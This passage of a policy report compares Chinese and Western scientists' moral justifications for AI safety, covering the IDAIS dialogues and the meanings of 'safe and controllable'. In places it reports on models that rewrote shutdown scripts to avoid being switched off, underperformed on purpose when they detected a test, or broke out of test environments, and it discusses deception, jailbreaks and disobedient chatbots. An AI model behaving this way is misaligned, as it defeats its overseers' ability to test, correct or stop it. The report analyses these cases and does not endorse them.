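# How Chinese and Western Scientists Justify AI Safety: Values, Wording and Shared Principles

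## The scientists, their joint meetings and the question of shared principles

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse, or people losing the ability to correct or stop a system. Since 2023, scientists at Chinese, North American and European institutions have signed several joint statements on the worst of these dangers. The statements appear in English and Chinese, and their signatories include several winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

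Chinese and Western scientists who sign the same text often defend it to their own publics in different moral terms. Chinese scientists work in a setting where the standard phrase for AI is "safe and controllable" (安全可控), and where official language also refers to people-centred development, harmony and the duties of a responsible major country. Western scientists more often appeal to human survival and dignity, or to individual rights and limits on power. Their signatures are therefore not enough to show whether the two groups share any principle or have only agreed on wording that both can accept.

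The scientists' reasons do not divide neatly between China and the West. In July 2024 Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told a conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a species many times more powerful than themselves, and that without action "we are going to be eliminated". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes the speech as an example of what Yao says inside China. In it he appeals to neither harmony nor the duty of a great power. Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, gives more than one kind of reason. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, he appealed to humanity as a whole and to future generations. Earlier that year, in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he gave a liberal reason,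 worrying that politicians might use AI to tighten their hold on power against their opponents.

### Five dialogues

Most of the joint statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first meeting, held in October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The non-profit research group FAR.AI organised it with the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Ditchley Foundation works for "the renewal of democratic societies, states and alliances", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). So two Tsinghua deans signed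 the first joint text at a meeting co-organised by a foundation with an openly liberal mission. Either the mission did not bother them or they did not think it had much to do with the text.

According to IDAIS, the scientists met again in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, in Venice on 5–8 September 2024 and in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, supports the series. It hosted the Venice meeting with the Berggruen Institute and the Shanghai meeting with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, co-hosted by Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded. As the technology has changed, the subject has shifted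 from red lines for AI systems in Beijing to AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks in London.

The participants went on to meet senior Chinese officials and company executives in Beijing and Shanghai, and a group of policymakers and the former Irish president Mary Robinson joined them on the second day in Venice. The drafters therefore knew who would read the text, which is one reason to be careful about treating its wording as evidence of what anyone believed.

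Singapore has run a series of meetings parallel to IDAIS, with meetings in April 2025 and May 2026. The second produced the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* makes a useful distinction between coordination between governments and research cooperation between the two countries, which yields technical knowledge, risk assessments and a shared vocabulary. Two groups can, however, share a vocabulary without sharing a principle.

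### Who counts as a Chinese AI safety scientist

This report classifies scientists as Chinese or Western by where they work, not by ethnicity, citizenship or belief. A Chinese AI safety scientist is a researcher or governance scholar at an institution in mainland China who has publicly addressed the risks of advanced AI, and a Western one does the same at an institution in North America or Europe. The signature lists show why the other criteria should not be used. Chen Xin, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, counts as Western. Zhang Ya-Qin counts as Chinese, although Tsinghua AIR describes him as a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI Safety Institute and signed in Beijing and Venice, belongs to neither group.

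Six people at Chinese institutions matter most for the comparison:

- Andrew Yao is China's only Turing Award winner. He is dean of two Tsinghua bodies, the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of AI, and his undergraduate "Yao Class" feeds leading Chinese start-ups and laboratories.
- Zhang Ya-Qin is founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) and a former president of the search company Baidu.
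- Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on brain-inspired AI and on ethics. He directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI.
- Xue Lan is a policy scholar. He heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and is dean of Schwarzman College, whose master's programme draws about 80 percent of its students from outside China.
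- Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre. He spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States, as *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* recounts, and later led AI at the retailer JD.com.
- Fu Ying is a diplomat by career and not a scientist. A former vice minister of foreign affairs, she leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy.

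Fu signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai and often speaks on the same platforms as the researchers, but her wording is better evidence of how a retired official presents Chinese policy than of what computer scientists think. Zhou attended the Shanghai dialogue, which his own laboratory co-hosted, but IDAIS does not list him among that meeting's signatories. His views are therefore evidence about Chinese scientists in general, and only indirectly about the people who signed.

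On the Western side, Bengio is a Turing Award winner and the founder of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that about a hundred experts contribute to. Geoffrey Hinton, professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, holds both a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, and signed for the first time in Beijing. Russell founded CHAI at Berkeley. Gillian Hadfield is the nearest counterpart to Xue: she came from the law faculty at Toronto and now holds a chair in AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University. ("Alignment" means making an AI system pursue the goals and values that its designers or users intend.)

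None of these scientists is typical of the profession in their country. Singer and colleagues describe the Chinese advocates of AI safety as an internationally connected group of policy entrepreneurs, and it is not unusual for senior Chinese researchers to have spent years at American institutions. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of the field in China, spent two years at the University of Illinois while he was helping to set up AI research at Tsinghua. The Western signatories are also a select group. The Standard's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* quotes Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The IDAIS signatories chose to attend, so their agreement should not be taken as the view of "China" or "the West".

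### What an epistemic community is

Political science has a concept for a network like this one. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of an issue of the journal *International Organization*, used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The members may come from different disciplines. Haas set four criteria for what they must have in common:

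1. Normative and principled beliefs, which supply a value-based reason for acting.
2. Causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their domain, from which they work out how a given policy would lead to a given result.
3. Notions of validity, meaning internal standards for weighing and accepting knowledge.
4. A common policy enterprise, a set of practices they direct at those problems, presumably from the conviction that human welfare will gain by it.

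The first two criteria do most of the sorting. Crossing them gives the grid by which Haas separates epistemic communities from other groups:

| | Causal beliefs shared | Causal beliefs not shared |
|---|---|---|
| **Principled beliefs shared** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **Principled beliefs not shared** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, bureaucratic agencies and coalitions |

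Haas illustrates the differences with the politics of whaling, where cetologists formed an epistemic community, managers of the whaling industry an economic interest group, and environmentalists a lobbying coalition. He expected the cetologists to withdraw from the policy debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. He also expected shared beliefs to help members of an epistemic community resist pressure to give the advice that high-level policymakers would like to hear. This second expectation matters a good deal for scientists who advise a one-party state, and it is also relevant to Western scientists with ties to AI companies.

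Members of an epistemic community can disagree with one another. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) studied the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control and found several factions that shared common ground against various rivals. Haas also accepted that communities can begin within single countries and become transnational as ideas spread through conferences, journals and joint research. He considered it strong evidence of a transnational community when people in different countries collaborate on a common policy agenda without a shared material interest. By that measure, five dialogues in less than three years are some evidence of such a community.

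*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* already applies the term to AI safety and attributes shared moral claims to the field. But shared principled beliefs should not be assumed for the Chinese and Western signatories taken together. Their expertise is undisputed, they keep meeting for a common purpose, and their statements commit them, at least on paper, to the same account of the danger. Their moral reasons are harder to establish because technical texts contain less evidence of them.

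### Separating the value from the forecast and the policy

Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, shows how the different kinds of belief fit together. "An AI system more capable than its operators may escape their control" is a causal belief. "Developers should have to satisfy a regulator before they deploy such a system" is a policy preference. Neither explains why losing control would be bad, and someone could accept the causal belief and welcome the outcome. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, came fairly close to doing so in a 2015 article, nine years before he signed the Beijing statement on red lines. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the article, in which he argued that machines might surpass the human brain. He hoped that humanity could merge into the "even more magnificent" evolution that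 followed, though he added that it remained to be seen whether angels or devils were coming.

The forecast justifies the policy only when combined with a principle, and several principles would do. A scientist might believe that human beings are entitled to decide their own future, that a state owes its people security, or that no company or ruler should hold unchecked power. Scientists with any of these beliefs could support the same regulator to prevent an AI from escaping human control. But they could disagree about a government that keeps a powerful AI system under perfect control and uses it to watch its own citizens. A scientist who reasons from state security may see a safety success, while one who reasons from limits on power sees what safety work should prevent. Scientists' judgments of such cases are better evidence of their principles than their signatures on a statement about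 runaway machines.

There are three possible findings, and each would leave different marks in the evidence.

Chinese and Western signatories may share one principle but word it differently for local audiences. If so, they should give the same reason in both languages and to both publics, even where official language offers something easier to say. Yao's Shanghai speech is evidence of this kind, although it is only one speech, by a man whose position is unusually secure. Almost everybody thinks that human extinction would be bad, so a principle that general would almost certainly turn up in both groups. To satisfy Haas's criterion in substance, the shared belief has to guide action, which means it must rule some actions out.

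They may instead support the same policy for different reasons. Haas found an example in the effort to control pollution in the Mediterranean, where groups of natural scientists allied with an ecological epistemic community. They partly shared its causal beliefs and policy concerns without adopting all of its values. He expected such alliances to be short-term. In AI safety, this kind of cooperation would last as long as the cases involved machines that nobody controls, but would weaken once the question became which people control them.

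The scientists may also use the same words with different meanings, in which case they don't really share even a policy. "Human control" is the obvious candidate, since the phrase doesn't specify whose control it is. Translation adds to the difficulty. In 2019 Fu led work on a set of AI principles whose wording Singer and colleagues translate as "safe/secure and controllable", because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety from accidents and security from threats. Such a misunderstanding can go unnoticed in a joint statement for years, until someone tries to write an enforceable rule.

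The same finding need not hold for every term or signatory. Yao and Bengio may well mean the same thing by "extinction" but different things by "control". Two scientists at Tsinghua may also differ from each other more than either does from a colleague in Montreal.

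## "Safe and controllable": who is to control what

The formula 安全可控 joins two adjectives. The first, *anquan* (安全), covers both "safe" and "secure" in English. Worn brakes in a lift are a safety problem, while somebody cutting the cable is a security problem. Chinese speakers usually make the distinction by adding a noun, as in 食品安全 (food safety), 网络安全 (cybersecurity) and 国家安全 (national security), but "AI *anquan*" (人工智能安全) can still mean safety, security or both. The second adjective, *kekong* (可控), means "controllable" and, like the English word, doesn't specify who is in control.

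Translators therefore have to choose each time. Their choices are easy to follow in CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), a set of voluntary promises by Chinese AI companies. CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a government-backed coalition of research institutions. It released the commitments in both languages at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The Chinese title contains *anquan* once, and the official English title has "Security and Safety" in its place. Further down, the same Chinese word turns into several different things:

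| Place in the text | Chinese | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 安全承诺 | Security and Safety Commitments |
| Commitment 2, on models | 安全可靠性 | safety and reliability |
| Commitment 3, on data | 数据安全 | data security |
| Commitment 6, on research | 前沿安全研究 | frontier safety and security research |
| Commitment 7, on cooperation | 安全治理 | AI safety, security and governance |

There is some logic to this. Data and infrastructure get "security", the reliability of a model gets "safety", and anything general gets both. The association's own name also changes on the way into English. In Chinese "development" comes before *anquan*, while in English "Safety" comes first. That order suits a body which, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries. (Concordia AI is a research group based in Beijing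 and Singapore.)

Twenty-two companies had signed by the time of the conference. They promise, among other things, to let specialist teams attack their models before release, to encrypt business data and to publish the limits of what their models can do. The government's texts are openly political, but none of the seven commitments mentions ideology or national security. "Security" in the English title mostly concerns hackers and leaks and has no political meaning here.

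### From bank computers to a "trusted tool"

The phrase is older than the present concern with AI. In September 2014 the China Banking Regulatory Commission told banks to adopt "secure and controllable" (安全可控) information technology and set a target of about 75 percent of the technology they used by 2019. The concern was that suppliers, especially foreign ones, might leave a back door in the equipment or stop delivering it, not that the computers would act on their own.

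The national AI plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017 called for the "safe, reliable and controllable" development of AI. Chinese diplomats still use the three adjectives. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeating them on 15 September 2026 while talking about AI "getting out of control". By then the phrase applied to the machine's own behaviour as well as its maker's. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) combines the two concerns by calling for "controllability" and governance based on human decision-making and supervision, and by asking exporters of AI to obey the laws and respect the values of the receiving country.

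The details are in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which has appeared every September since 2024. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, writes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that also polices online speech. The Framework is guidance, not law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates maintain the regulator's influence over AI policy.

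TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists AI's escape from human control last among its risks. It appears under "ethical risks", after discrimination and the disruption of the traditional social order, and the heading places it "in the future". The description is still dramatic: AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans.

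Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, it kept the structure of the first version and added a scheme for grading risks by severity. It also added a governance principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) uses the document as a guide to how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks, and finds growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter.

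The formula then received its most prominent endorsement when President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, before delegates from more than 100 countries and international organisations. His speech, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Xi, 2026), makes four proposals, and the heading of the second asks for greater awareness of risk and for AI that is *anquan kekong*. Xi said AI should become humanity's "trusted tool" (可信工具), although the conference's theme was "intelligent partners". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always stays under human control. He later compared AI to a thoroughbred that should run both fast and steadily, which implies a rider, but he did not say who the rider was.

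Immediately after the sentence on human control, Xi objected to countries that stretch the concept of national security in AI and put their own security above that of others. He named no country, but American restrictions on chip exports are the obvious target. His audience in Shanghai heard the same word, *anquan*, for the AI he wants and the argument he rejects, but English translators have to use "safe" for the first and "security" for the second.

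Two months later TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the Framework's guiding principle is to strengthen awareness of risk and ensure *anquan kekong*, the heading from Xi's speech. The Framework also repeats, word for word, his sentence on laws, monitoring and human control. These matches are poor evidence of what any expert believes, because drafters in Beijing have good reason to copy the president.

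The technical passages are better evidence because the speech contains nothing like them. TC260 cites industry reports of models that refused a user's command to shut down and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script. Other models detected that they were being tested and performed badly on purpose, or broke out of an isolated test environment into real systems. TC260 now lists such behaviour, in the present tense, among the inherent risks of models. The preface warns of AI that improves itself at a speed and in a direction that people may fail to foresee or master. Version 1.0 promised timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and version 3.0 adds the survival and development of humanity to that list.

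### Control over machines, over content and over supply

In the passages on shutdown scripts and self-improvement, people are to control machines. China's May 2026 policy on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) uses "control" in the same sense. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that the policy treats "operational loss of control" as a security risk and calls for users to keep the final decision. But "people" could mean the user, the developer or humanity, and their interests can differ. TC260 complains in version 3.0 that the makers of closed models design the safeguards alone, by rules that outsiders cannot inspect and users cannot adjust. It sees the opposite problem in open models, where anyone can remove the safeguards and nobody can repair every copy.

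Elsewhere the state is to control what AI produces and what people do with it. In version 1.0, TC260 warns in a single sentence that AI-generated content can threaten citizens' lives and property, national security and "ideological security". Another passage concerns "cognitive warfare", the use of AI to shape public values and interfere in a country's social system. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, reports that both concerns remain in version 3.0. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was blunter in a September 2026 article. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* quotes him as saying that rumours hostile forces make with AI threaten China's political, institutional and ideological *anquan*. Chen is responsible for the regime's security, so his usage doesn't show how computer scientists use the word.

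The oldest meaning, a nation's control over its own supply chain, has survived from the banking rules. One of the inherent safety risks of AI listed in Version 1.0 is that "certain countries" will use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. Version 3.0 repeats the point and adds services. A Western reader would recognise this as trade policy and be surprised to find it in the same chapter as a model's false statements. The grouping makes sense if *anquan* is read as security of supply, as in "food security" or "energy security".

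OhmyNews concludes that the United States sees the risk as technology escaping human control, while China sees it as technology escaping the order of state and society. This oversimplifies China's position, because Version 3.0 includes a box on models that resist shutdown, which TC260 placed near the front. A fairer reading is that the Framework treats the two concerns as compatible, with the state supervising companies, companies supervising models, and domestic chips keeping foreigners from interfering with either. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes such a chain of supervision, in which government departments set rules and monitor, while companies build safety requirements into every step from design to retirement.

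A system can be under one of these kinds of control without being under the others. A country that owns its whole supply chain may still build a machine that nobody can stop, and a perfectly obedient model may run on imported chips and publish whatever its user likes. The phrase "safe and controllable" does not rank these kinds of control, so a speaker's examples are the best guide to its meaning.

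### What Yao, Zheng and Zhou mean by control

Andrew Yao's argument concerns control of machines, not ideology or foreign chips. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, quotes his 2025 warning: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." He asked for attention to "existential risks" from AI. Deception matters for this kind of control because people correct a system based on what they see it do. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, its operators can stop it but see no reason to.

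According to Concordia AI, Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, argued at the 2025 World AI Conference that AI was already showing some capacity to improve itself. Once it took charge of its own training, he said, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". The preface to version 3.0 makes nearly the same point fourteen months later. The similarity does not prove that Zheng influenced the preface, though he had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025.

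He also warned that a company or country that hurries AI into use may gain a temporary strategic advantage but weaken human oversight. This sits awkwardly with the official formula, which treats development and *anquan* as mutually supportive, because it suggests that a nation's drive to get ahead can conflict with people's control over machines. Concordia AI found only one slide on safety in Zheng's talk, and he had not spoken publicly on the subject before, so the remark is weak evidence of a broader philosophy.

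Zhou Bowen also talks about machines, but he differs on where safety lies. His "45-degree law" requires safety to advance at the same rate as capability, with yellow lines as warnings and red lines as limits. In 2025 he added a five-level scale for general AI. At the fourth level, where a system outperforms 99 percent of human experts in many domains, Zhou expects it to have reflective abilities that evolve and help to keep it safe. Concordia AI reports this in paraphrase, and the idea remains vague. Still, it seems to follow that part of the safety has to be in the machine, since most people could no longer judge its work and so could not keep it safe only by watching it from outside.

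The risk framework that Zhou's laboratory wrote with Concordia AI fits this reading. Its red lines concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between systems. They do not cover supply chains or ideological security. "Persuasion and manipulation" comes closest to content control, and a censor might find uses for it, but it concerns how a model can affect people's judgment, not which opinions they may read.

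Wang Yingchun, a colleague at the same laboratory, uses *anquan* more broadly. In a commentary on the regulator's website, reported by China Daily, he welcomed version 2.0 and called its new aim of keeping technology under human control a "major leap". He said the Framework sets a minimum that must be met for national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. That sentence lists public order alongside human extinction as though they were the same kind of concern. The place of publication may explain some of this, since people writing for a regulator's website tend to write as regulators do.

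The scientists are also less confident than Chinese officials that AI can be controlled. Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. To them, "controllable" is a standard that a product can meet if developers follow the rules. Zeng Yi doubts that anyone knows how to meet it for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In an April 2026 discussion with the American senator Bernie Sanders, quoted by MIRI, he said that there was neither scientific evidence nor "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough". If he is right, regulators could not certify that a superintelligence is controllable, even if they required it to be.

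All this evidence is biased, because Concordia AI and MIRI both look for Chinese statements about extreme risks and so naturally find remarks about losing control of machines. The quotations show that Yao, Zheng and Zeng mean control of machines when they talk about control, but not whether they would object to the state's control of content or consider it a separate matter.

### "Human control", "alignment" and "security" in Western usage

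Western scientists and companies use "human control" mainly for people's control over machines, and they are hardly clearer about which people. Google DeepMind's safety rules for its most advanced models are typical. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version, which, according to Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind updates AI safety framework for advanced risks*, covers AI that might override its operators' control or their attempts to shut it down. TC260's box on shutdown scripts describes almost exactly the same behaviour, but the person whose order the machine ignores is a "user" there and an "operator" in Digital Watch's summary. This difference matters little as long as users and operators want the same thing.

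Control is the ability to stop or correct a system, whatever its goals, whereas alignment concerns what those goals are. A misaligned system may be harmless because its operators have confined it, and a well-aligned one may be impossible to stop. Version 3.0 uses the Chinese word for alignment, 对齐, in two settings. TC260 writes that poor "safety alignment" leaves a model without a firm grasp of safety rules, and a Western engineer would agree. But TC260 also writes that false or biased training data disturbs a model's "value alignment" and may even lead it to produce illegal information, which in China includes a good deal of political speech. Chinese law is therefore part of what the model is aligned to, though the method is the same.

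The usual Western definition, which refers to "designers or users", does not settle whose values count either, since the designer may be a government ministry. Xi wants "the common values of all humanity" to shape the values of AI, a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy that sounds more inclusive than either definition. Alignment research looks for reliable ways of putting goals into machines, so scientists can agree to fund it without agreeing on any of the goals.

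"Security" looks like the closest Western match for the political side of *anquan*, and some Western texts now pair it with "safety", as the Chinese commitments do. In the *Safety and Security Chapter* of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025) write that the code aims for a high level of protection of "health, safety, and fundamental rights", including democracy and the rule of law. This wording lists fundamental rights separately from safety. TC260's version 1.0 instead places privacy, citizens' property and ideological security all under *anquan*, and does not indicate which should yield when they conflict.

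The British and American governments have both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A Chinese reader could miss the British change, since 人工智能安全研究所 can translate both the old and new British names.

In one respect, the British institute's change of name to "security" moved it away from *anquan*. The government said the renamed institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrower task excludes the content of speech, which the Chinese Framework includes in *anquan*.

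### A censor that never disobeys

A chatbot could stop whenever its operators tell it to, hide nothing from their tests and never try to copy itself. It could also always refuse to discuss a political event that the government has banned from public debate.

If "safe and controllable" means that people control machines, the censored chatbot is safe, because its operators can inspect it, correct it and switch it off. They could also remove the censorship, and their unwillingness to do so is not a defect in the machine.

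If "safe and controllable" means that the state controls content, the chatbot is safe because it censors. TC260 warns in version 1.0 that a model without robust security mechanisms may produce illegal or damaging information when users enter harmful content. A franker chatbot would be more dangerous by that standard, which measures safety by how rarely a forbidden answer gets through.

When "safe and controllable" refers to a nation's control over its supply chain, it depends on where the chips and software come from, not on the chatbot's opinions. In this sense, the same censored chatbot is safe if it runs on domestic processors and unsafe if Washington can cut off the next delivery of chips.

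Most of the Western vocabulary provides no clearer grounds for objecting to the chatbot. It is under human control, and it is aligned with its designers, though perhaps not with a user who wants an honest answer about the past. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's 2026 research agenda puts defining a system's purpose and testing whether it works as specified in separate fields, and covers the risk of losing control in another chapter. The chatbot would pass the test and do well on loss of control, so whatever is wrong with it lies in its purpose. A Western scientist who wants to call it wrong has to appeal to something like the fundamental rights in the European code, and many would probably call the chatbot both safe and an instrument of repression.

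This affects joint research because engineers can use much the same methods to train a model to refuse recipes for nerve gas and questions about a banned event. Better protection against users who trick a model out of its refusals strengthens both kinds of refusal. In version 3.0, TC260 describes such tricks as attacks that make a model bypass its guardrails and produce illegal information, which covers both would-be poisoners and dissidents. A Chinese and a Western laboratory could therefore publish a joint paper on robust refusals in good faith while disagreeing about what a model should refuse.

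If the chatbot instead decides that people deserve to know about the banned event and tells them against its instructions, it plainly fails under the state's control of content. It also fails as a machine under people's control, because TC260 and Google DeepMind want to prevent systems from "refusing user instructions" and overriding an operator. A scientist who cares most about individual rights might welcome the answer but still be alarmed by the disobedience, since the same system may later disobey a doctor for bad reasons. The published warnings of Yao, Zheng and Zhou do not discuss either version of this case. Their concern with deception and self-improvement gives them reason to fear the disobedient chatbot, but not to object to the obedient one.

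## People-centred development and the Western idea of human-centred AI

China officially describes the purpose of AI with two phrases. The first, "people-centred" (以人为本, literally "taking people as the root"), means that technology should serve people's welfare. The second, "AI for good" (智能向善), concerns how people use AI. On AI for good, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks countries to respect international law, follow humanity's "common values" and keep AI away from terrorists and organised crime.

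Both phrases are also used outside China. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, runs a yearly AI for Good summit, and Western governments speak of "human-centred" AI, which Chinese translators usually render as 以人为本. The wording is therefore easy to agree on, but it is harder to agree on whether "people" means humanity as a whole or each person separately, and on what one person may demand when their interests conflict with humanity's.

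### From the root of the state to the purpose of development

The Chinese phrase appears in the *Guanzi*, an ancient collection traditionally credited to the minister Guan Zhong, who died in 645 BC. The *Guanzi* advises an ambitious ruler to begin by taking people as the root, since the state is firm when the root is in good order and in danger when it is not. People matter in this passage because the ruler's power depends on them.

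In *"人本"与"民本"* (2005), Li Cunshan, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, distinguishes two ideas that older texts often treat as one. *Renben* (人本) values human beings above gods and things, and Li considers it the counterpart of Western humanism. *Minben* (民本) concerns the people in relation to the state and its rulers. Confucian thinkers made *minben* a standard for judging rulers. Mencius ranked the people above the ruler, and Xunzi wrote that Heaven had set up the ruler for the people's sake. But the tradition did not extend to government by the people. Li finds *minben* closer to economic and social rights than to civil and political ones, and he wants China to move from *minben* to democracy, with elections and limits on power.

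The Communist Party adopted 以人为本 ("people-centred") in 2003, under Hu Jintao. *"以人为本"与"为人民服务"辨析* (Yang Jinhai, 2008) quotes Hu's 2004 definition of it as meeting people's growing material and cultural needs, protecting their economic, political and cultural rights and interests, and letting everybody share the fruits of development. *科学发展观* (Zhong Ruitian and Liang Ying, 2012) sets out the Party's formula, in which development is the "first essential" and 以人为本 is its purpose. An official who calls AI people-centred is therefore usually talking about economic development too.

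Chinese scholars have disagreed about whether the phrase includes individual rights. Yang, then a senior official at the Party's translation bureau, reported that some people dismissed the phrase as a bourgeois slogan. He disagreed, writing that it covered human rights and the protection of every person's due rights. Xu Chun's 2004 article on humans and nature, *以人为本与人类中心主义辨析*, included dignity, equal human rights and individuality, and proposed adding the survival of humanity as the ultimate concern. Zhang Ligang, a law lecturer at Shandong Police College, argued in 2010 against reading the phrase as "taking people's rights as the root", an interpretation he described as typical of one school of jurisprudence. So a Chinese scientist who calls AI people-centred could mean something close to Western humanism, or could mean that the state should raise living standards.

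### "The rights and interests of humanity"

The people-centred clause of the 2023 Initiative gives AI development a goal and two conditions. The Chinese text and the official English differ in small ways that matter:

| | Chinese | Official English | More literal English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 增进人类共同福祉 | increasing the wellbeing of humanity | advancing humanity's common well-being |
| First condition | 保障社会安全 | ensuring social security | keeping society safe and secure |
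| Second condition | 尊重人类权益 | respecting the rights and interests of humanity | (the same) |

"Social security" is an unfortunate translation because English readers will think of pensions. The Chinese word is again *anquan*, and the condition is that AI must not endanger society. This condition comes before respect for rights in the list, but the order is only weak evidence that the items are ranked by importance.

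The second condition uses 人类权益 rather than 人权, the ordinary Chinese term for human rights. 人类 means humankind, and 权益 combines "rights" (权利) with "interests" (利益). Human rights belong to each person and, in liberal thought, limit what a government may do even for a good cause, whereas the interests of humankind can be added together, so a large gain for many people may outweigh a loss for a few. The word 权利 occurs twice in the Chinese text, both times for the rights of countries. The text does give individuals some protection for their privacy and personal data and against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender.

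The Initiative's wording is good evidence of what Chinese diplomats prefer but poor evidence of what Chinese scientists think, and its omission of 人权 (human rights) should not be given too much weight. Hu's 2004 definition also used 权益 (rights and interests), so the drafters may just have used a stock term. Official Chinese does use 人权, and the constitution has promised since 2004 that the state will respect and protect human rights. Chinese scholars use the English term too. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu et al., 2024), which sets out Zhou Bowen's "45-degree law", lists "aligning AI systems with human rights" among the tasks of governance. The people-centred passage in the *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, which the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences wrote with other Chinese universities and think tanks, calls for respect for "human rights and interests", which could mean "human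 rights, and interests" or "the rights and interests of humans".

The Western texts are clearer about who holds the rights. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under these principles, those who build and use AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The principles also mention the dignity and autonomy of individuals. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 promotes "human-centric" AI along with protection of the fundamental rights in the EU's charter, which individuals can invoke in court. The OECD also lists inclusive growth and well-being first among its principles, so concern for welfare is not unique to China. The OECD and EU texts add individual rights to the welfare goal, while the Initiative mostly leaves them out.

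China has accepted the Western wording at least once, in 2019, when the G20, of which it is a member, endorsed AI principles that included the OECD's clause on human rights and democratic values. The 2023 Initiative, which China wrote alone, also lists "democracy" and "freedom" among humanity's common values, after peace and development. However, a government can endorse these terms without accepting that citizens may invoke them against it.

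### A patient who objects

Suppose a regional health service introduces an AI system that learns from every patient's records. It finds cancers earlier, and people in the region live longer on average. One woman objects to the use of her records. The service uses them anyway because the system becomes less accurate as people drop out.

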